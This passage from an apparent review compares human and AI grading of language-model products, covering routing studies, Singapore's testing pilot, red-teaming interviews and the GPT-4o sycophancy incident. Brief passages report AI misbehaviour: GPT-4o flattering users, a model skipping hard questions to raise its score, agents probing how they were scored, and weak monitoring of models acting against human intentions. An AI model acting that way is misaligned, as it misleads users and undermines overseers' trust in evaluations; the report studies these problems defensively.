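AdaTest also helped find a fault that a repair had introduced. Microsoft trained a classifier on its failures with statements about immigration, and the classifier then passed those tests. But in a new round of testing, it labelled nearly all such statements neutral, including the negative ones. Training on the new failures fixed this too. In another trial, a team had spent three months on a model that finds to-do items in meeting notes. Four hours with AdaTest raised the model's F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, from 0.66 to 0.77 on unseen notes. The trial didn't compare this with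 four hours of work using another method, so some of the gain might have come from the extra work alone.

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) thought that AdaTest left too much of the direction to the AI. Their version, AdaTest++, lets users describe the tests they want in ordinary language, such as sentences about friendship. The researchers also watched six experts on algorithmic harm at work and turned their habits into reusable requests. One request is for tests that fit a sentence pattern, so that a user who has seen one failure can check whether it is part of a wider problem. Users can also mark a result "Not sure".

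Six people from the technology industry then tried the tool for half an hour each. Three tested a sentiment classifier and three tested a question-answering bot. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute, which is within the range for the original AdaTest. People in the earlier studies had an easier task because they were given a topic and starting tests. Without a direct comparison, though, nobody can tell whether the additions to the tool helped.

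The AI wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot, but people supplied much of the direction for what to test. One participant noticed a child's maths textbook nearby and started asking arithmetic questions, while another asked the kind of travel questions they usually typed into a search engine. Later, surprising results from the AI's tests gave them new ideas. The six participants created 27 topics and only two overlapped, so a seventh person would probably have found something new.

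In this study, GPT-3 both wrote the tests and powered the bot. It could write questions that it answered wrongly because people, not GPT-3, decided whether an answer was right.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

When people and an AI share grading, the AI usually grades the cases where its confidence is high and people grade the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They trained a grader to split a sentence into claims, search the web for evidence and rate the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The grader made 50 attempts at each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common rating.

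The grader was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of online workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the grader was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers were right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the grader's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, with people checking 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be a little smaller.

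Later attempts on a wider range of tasks gained almost nothing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, paired online workers with GPT-5-mini on tasks ranging from reading long stories to spotting deceptive AI behaviour. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, people 49.9%, and the best rule for routing questions between them 69.3%. In a study this size, the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so combining their answers could add little. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

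Sampura Research, the nonprofit whose plans Myers West criticised for lacking specific use cases, hopes to build a better judge, which might call in a person when the AI is unsure. Sampura intends to compare it publicly with human-only and AI-only graders, and the founders accept that AI alone may turn out to be best. The judge is still being planned, so there are no results yet.

However, Sampura's researchers have published a study of the methods such a judge might use. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions from eight sets on subjects such as unsafe plans by AI agents, deception and bias. Three online workers answered each question. Their majority answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

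People also gave better second opinions than another AI did. Human errors correlated at 0.41 with the models' errors, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60 with each other.

Shi and colleagues couldn't find a rule that reliably picked the right source, human or AI. They tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, and for each one took the rule that did best on the test questions. Even with that advantage, the results averaged 0.3 points below always using whichever of the two was more accurate.

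The models' stated confidence was too weak a signal for routing. A right answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Gemini it was 68%. Confidence was a much better guide for DeepMind's grader, which was trained for a single task and used web searches. A developer with a similarly narrow task has some reason to try routing, but should test it on that task first.

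Routing also can't catch mistakes that the grader makes with high confidence. If the pharmacy's grader makes the same error about a dose as the assistant, its confidence may be high, and the reply will never reach a pharmacist. So people should also review some replies chosen at random. The prediction-powered estimate needs this random sample anyway, because the grader's bias on low-confidence replies may differ greatly from its bias on the others.

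### Over-reliance on AI help

Another option is to show people the AI's work before they decide. They may then over-rely on the AI and accept mistakes they would have caught on their own.

Jain and colleagues showed different groups of workers different parts of their grader's output, on the sentences where it was least confident. When the grader was right, workers without help were right 71.3% of the time, and workers who saw its reasoning and verdicts were right about 85% of the time. When the grader was wrong, workers who saw the same output were significantly less accurate than those without help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the rating might be incorrect didn't prevent this.

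Showing workers only the search results and selected quotations worked better. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% where the grader was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. Giving workers two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't help them.

With a majority vote of workers who saw the evidence, routing reached 91.3% over all the sentences. Some of that result may have come from the workers' practice, since the researchers drew repeatedly on the same pool. In a later round, workers without help had improved, and routing with them reached 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing workers the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them perform worse.

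Shi and colleagues found that people relied too much on Sonnet even when it didn't state a verdict. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and only 20.6% with it. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time on two of the question sets. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so perhaps the reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive.

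Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better where Sonnet was right. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that people made fewer useful corrections. Because of how people were assigned to conditions, the study can't prove that the help caused the change, but the pattern matches the DeepMind experiment.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and send people the parts where its confidence was low. This helped with long texts and factual questions, but not with deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model's questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

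### Rules that change as people grade

The corrections above treat the human label as fixed, but people often change their minds about what counts as a failure. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw this while testing EvalGen, a tool for building graders. GPT-4 suggests criteria for a good answer and writes several possible checks for each, as code or as instructions for an AI grader. Meanwhile, the user marks answers good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

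Shankar and colleagues had nine people who build products with language models grade the answers of a program that picks out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret existing ones. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One of the two who graded before choosing criteria found rules missing from the program's instructions. The researchers call this change in criteria *criteria drift* and conclude that people can't settle all the criteria before they have seen answers.

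The study was small and each session lasted about an hour, but the same problem could arise at the pharmacy. A pharmacist might pass 40 replies that give the correct adult dose, then read a reply to a parent asking about a child and start failing any reply that doesn't ask the patient's age. The first 40 labels would then follow a different rule from the rest. A grader trained on all of them would learn a mixture of the two rules, and a failure rate estimated from them would combine two definitions of failure. Marking cases like the parent's question "Not sure", as in AdaTest++, at least makes them easy to find again.

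Having a human choose the criteria improved the checks in one of the two trials the researchers ran without outside participants. In the trial on product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, compared with 49% for a fully automatic method, and both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. In the trial on summaries of medical calls, both caught only a third of the bad summaries. The nine participants were divided on whether the checks matched their own grades, with an average rating of 3.8 out of 7. EvalGen was given only 16 graded answers in each trial, so a tool like this seems better suited to drafting a grader than to producing the final version.

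### Dividing the work

Suppose the pharmacy chain has 40 hours of pharmacists' time, enough to judge 1,200 replies at two minutes each. It makes sense to use the first 100 or so replies to settle the grading rule. The pharmacists grade them, discuss the unclear cases, write down what they decide and regrade the batch. They also choose topics for the AI test writer and throw out tests that aren't real failures. This takes some of the same 40 hours, but the AdaTest studies suggest it is where people are most useful.

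The AI grader then reads every reply. The pharmacists label perhaps 700 replies chosen at random from ordinary use, without seeing the AI's verdicts. If the failure rate is 10% and the grader is like the one in the first example, the weighted estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the pharmacists' labels alone. The sample must exclude tests that the AI wrote to cause failures, since they would inflate the estimated failure rate.

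The remaining 400 replies could come from those the grader flagged and those it was unsure about. Flagged replies are the safer choice if the aim is to find failures. The evidence for sending uncertain ones to people is mixed, though all three routing studies used online workers. Pharmacists might correct many more of the grader's mistakes about medicines, but none of these studies tested that. For both kinds of reply, the tool should show the relevant passage of the leaflet and hide the grader's verdict until the pharmacist has decided.

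The developer can check whether the routing is worthwhile by including some replies for which it already knows the right verdict. If the combined verdicts on these are no more accurate than the grader's own, the pharmacists' time would be better spent reviewing additional replies chosen at random.

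## Reports from practice

Experiments leave out much of what makes testing difficult at work, such as missing data, short deadlines and clients who can't yet say what a good answer looks like. Pilots, interviews and incident reports cover these problems, but without a comparison group they can't show how much AI testers add to human testing.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the pilot paired 17 organisations that had products built on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including the US, Germany and Hong Kong.

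The organisers shared Strait's view that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe product. Their rules required an outside firm to test the whole product, which had to be live or planned for release. Sixteen of the 17 products were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public.

Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most for its product. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete answers, for 15 products, followed by breaches of regulations and unsafe content, for nine each. Five organisations were concerned about unfair bias. The table gives some examples.

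| Product | Main concern | Some of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital's summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or wrong follow-up advice | Comparison with an expert's answers and with medical guidelines |
| Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers | Unsafe content, invented answers, needless refusals | Automated attacks and simulated travellers |
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Comparison of outcomes by sex and race |
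| Standard Chartered's email drafts for wealth managers | Breaches of rules on investment advice | Rates of invented and contradictory statements, and similarity of drafts from the same inputs |
| Fourtitude's customer service chatbot | Offence to religious, cultural or racial groups in Malaysia | Attacks generated from local examples |
| Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigations | Wrong names, dates or amounts | 100 typical queries with errors and gaps added |

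The hiring tool's testers used impact ratios. If the tool recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. This test doesn't need a grader, because each recommendation is already a yes or a no.

The firms spent so much time deciding what to test that they had little left for testing. Most used a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks. A few hundred tests can't rule out rare failures, especially if a firm splits them among several risks.

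Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, and some used AI test writers to produce it. To test a road safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot relied on. This is quick, but it probably doesn't test how the chatbot responds when a driver asks about something the document leaves out. The firm Guardrails AI worked with Changi Airport staff to describe different kinds of traveller, then generated many questions that these travellers might ask.

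A second firm, PRISM Eval, attacked the airport's chatbot with a tool that revises each attempt based on the last reply. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), an AI grader inside the tool scored the replies. A tool like this relies on its grader's scores both to guide the next attack and to supply the final result.

### How people checked the graders

AI graders were common in the pilot. The main report gives the number of products using them as 14 in its text and 13 in its table. For human review, it gives 13 in the text and 14 in the table. Many testers used both, and had people judge small custom tests and check samples of the AI verdicts. Some also used statistical methods to check the graders.

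Human experts also had to decide what the graders should measure. A "faithfulness" score, for instance, can measure whether the source supports a statement or only whether the source doesn't contradict it. If a pharmacy leaflet doesn't mention alcohol and the assistant says a glass of wine is fine, the reply fails under the first meaning and passes under the second. A standard score for summaries may also give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps can make a summary of a colonoscopy report useless.

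Changi General Hospital's product summarises medical reports and recommends when a patient should have the next check-up. Its tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with an expert's answer, then added two tests of the intermediate steps. The first compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's list. The second ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree and compared the recommendations. Both added tests used ordinary computer code, so neither depended on an AI grader.

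Testing the steps can also reveal answers that are right by luck. If the model misreads the number of polyps but the wrong number leads to the same check-up date as the right one, a test of the recommendation alone would miss the mistake, and the same mistake might give another patient the wrong date.

The pilot report also includes short articles by the testing firms. In one, Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a grader from the same family as the tested model may be biased, but adds that PwC had not observed this in its own work so far. That is weak reassurance, because a firm would notice such a bias only if it compared the grader with human labels or with graders from other families, and Bates doesn't describe such a comparison. PwC still holds that AI graders should supplement expert judgement, and that experts should check a smaller sample.

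### What the pilot left unmeasured

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation chose not to ask for the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, since few would want a government agency to see their products' failures. But although the pilot provides good evidence about what testers do, it provides almost no evidence about how well the testing works. The main report can't show how many faults the firms found, how often graders agreed with people or how many faults both missed.

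The testing firms have a commercial interest in presenting their methods as useful. The pilot's advice on building AI graders is mostly about careful prompting, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have helped.

The organisers nearly had a comparison of tools at Changi Airport, where two firms tested the same chatbot. But PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot to find unsafe content, while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers and also looked for invented answers and needless refusals. Any difference in their findings could therefore come from the tasks rather than the tools.

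A proper comparison would be affordable. Two teams, only one of them using AI testers, could each spend 50 hours testing the same product for the same risks. Experts who don't know which team found which fault would decide which faults are real. Testing one product would show little, because one team might be better than the other, but testing 20 products with teams assigned at random could show whether AI testers help.

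### From the pilot to official guidance

The pilot's most concrete result is a set of voluntary guidelines, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The 2025 draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added bias in decisions. It designed the guidelines to align with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and its companion profile for generative AI.

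IMDA compares three kinds of automated grader. Fixed rules are cheap and always give the same verdict on the same answer, but they miss anything that requires interpretation. Prompted models are more flexible, though they can be inconsistent and may favour longer answers. Fine-tuned models follow a specific safety standard more closely and more consistently, but they cost more to set up and may not work well on other tasks.

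The experiments support the warning about other tasks better than the claim that fine-tuning improves consistency. In the study by Feng and colleagues, fine-tuning usually made graders more consistent, but a small general model did better than any of the fine-tuned graders.

IMDA's testing toolkit uses a fine-tuned grader, LlamaGuard-2-8B, for one public benchmark of harmful requests. IMDA chose this Meta model, which is trained to recognise unsafe content, because it missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives. A developer who wants to count refusals instead has to switch to another grader. IMDA advises that all automated graders should "supplement (not replace) expert human judgement", especially where the stakes are high. It is most cautious about subjective topics, on which people also disagree.

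IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Even if none of them produced a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6% to 10% for the narrow topic and 1.5% to 3% for the wider one. Tests of this size are enough to find common faults, but a pharmacy would need many more questions to test answers about doses.

IMDA's January 2026 guidelines repeat a mistake from the pilot. In an article for the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote that it takes about 10,000 tests to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. That many tests would include at least one such failure only about 63% of the time (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 tests. A developer who relied on the lower figure would be far too confident after 10,000 tests without a failure.

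The pilot also led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which started on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 products by May 2026. The newer products include a chatbot that gives junior doctors guidance on treatment and doses, and one that offers emotional support to children. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes how one testing firm in the Sandbox combines AI-written test data, AI grading and validation by human experts.

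Several pilot participants had asked for common standards and a way to accredit testers. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). In May it announced an accreditation scheme, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Assessors check a firm's services against guidelines such as IMDA's, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation states that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a product is safe, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to the product.

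Accreditation could raise the standard of testing, but only to the extent that the guidelines are right. Requiring firms to publish how often their AI graders agree with people would be more direct. GovTech Singapore's *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) could help, since it calibrates AI graders against human labels and measures their reliability.

### Government tests in several languages

Government institutes have also tested models together. In one exercise led by Singapore, they gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. An AI model graded the answers, and people from the participating countries checked its grades. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the checkers wrote down their reasons whenever they disagreed with the grader. They also added a "not applicable" label partway through, after discussing answers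 that didn't fit the existing labels.

The checkers had little control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenyan staff labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. If the definition of harm misses something that matters in Kenya, careful labelling won't reveal it.

A later exercise tested AI agents, and this time Kenya contributed ten of the tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Two AI graders and human annotators judged each agent's whole record of work. The main measure of the graders was

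discrepancy rate = (tasks where the person and the grader disagree)/(tasks that the person marked pass or fail).

The discrepancy rate leaves out tasks that people marked "not applicable", an option the graders didn't have. If a person marks 10 of 100 tasks that way and disagrees with the grader on 9 of the other 90, the discrepancy rate is 10%. If a developer later uses the grader alone, the grader will still pass or fail tasks like those 10, even though nobody has checked its verdicts on such tasks.

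The people could also see the graders' verdicts while they worked. In experiments, people often follow an AI's mistaken verdict, so the measured discrepancy may be too low. Hiding the verdicts for even a fifth of the tasks would show how much difference this makes.

### Why red-teaming researchers trust people more

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Most of them trusted human judgement more than AI graders. One said people have a precision that models lack, and another wanted more people to check whether AI verdicts match what the public expects.

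Yet only eight of the 22 participants reported using any human evaluation. People are hard to recruit, and one participant had helped run a contest that produced more than two million conversations, too many to read.

Some of the hardest cases required knowledge that neither the researchers nor their graders had. A model may answer a request for dangerous instructions with something that sounds alarming but wouldn't work, and it can take a specialist to tell. Two of the 22 participants weren't sure whether repeating a song's lyrics counted as a copyright violation. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

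One participant complained that a grader could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. The participant thought outright mistakes were rare, but said of such a method, "even if it is accurate, it cannot be trusted". Inconsistent scoring is most serious when a developer uses a fixed threshold to decide whether a model is safe enough.

Suppose the pharmacy will release its assistant only if the grader fails at most 7 of 300 replies. The grader always passes 280 of them, but the other 20 are borderline and it fails each one half the time. The assistant will meet the threshold in about 13% of runs. If the team runs the grader four times and keeps the best result, the assistant's chance of meeting the threshold rises to about 43%, though the assistant hasn't changed.

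The team can avoid this by deciding in advance how many times to run the grader and averaging the results. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, similarly recommend repeated runs, because an attack's success rate can vary between sessions. Averaging won't correct an error that the grader makes every time.

Other participants worried about cost and about how little anyone tests graders before using them. One lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its red-teaming broke the terms of use. The same can happen to outside researchers who use a company's model as their grader.

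The interviews are good evidence of what researchers worry about, but not of whether people are more accurate than AI graders. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three came from industry. Most had no criteria for choosing their human raters, and one acknowledged that anonymous online workers may rush. In the experiments on combining verdicts, AI graders were often more accurate than such workers. The participants' trust in people may be justified for experts but not for raters chosen only because they are available.

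Some of these concerns had already come up in 2024, when the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Strait then worked, interviewed experts on evaluating foundation models (another name for general-purpose models). The experts saw limits in benchmarks, in red-teaming, and in testing a model apart from the products built on it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and soon published an account of what had gone wrong.

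Before the release, the automated evaluations mostly looked good, and a small group of ordinary users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the evaluations and the user trial, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

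OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early.

The automated evaluations missed the sycophancy that people noticed, mainly because none of them tested for it. A grader with clear instructions might well have found it. Human judgments also contributed to the mistake. The users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI thought that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the problem.

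The case also lacks a comparison group of harmless updates. If testers feel that something is off before half of those too, their unease is a weak warning, but if they rarely do, OpenAI should have stopped the release. A company can measure how often this happens by having testers record their concerns, and how strongly they hold them, before every release, then checking later which ones were right.

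### Models that work on their own tests

AI also helps maintain the software that runs the tests. Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, that the model had helped debug the tools used to evaluate it.

A model could distort the results this way without bad intentions. Suppose the software crashes on some difficult questions, and the model stops the crashes by skipping those questions. The evaluation then runs and the score goes up. An engineer can catch this by running the repaired software on old answers whose verdicts are known. If the verdicts or the number of graded answers change, someone should find out why.

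Deliberate interference by tested models is also becoming a practical concern. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation tried to find out how they were being scored, so developers have good reason to keep the grading code where the tested model can't read or change it.

Outside reviewers can check a developer's methods as well as its results. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.
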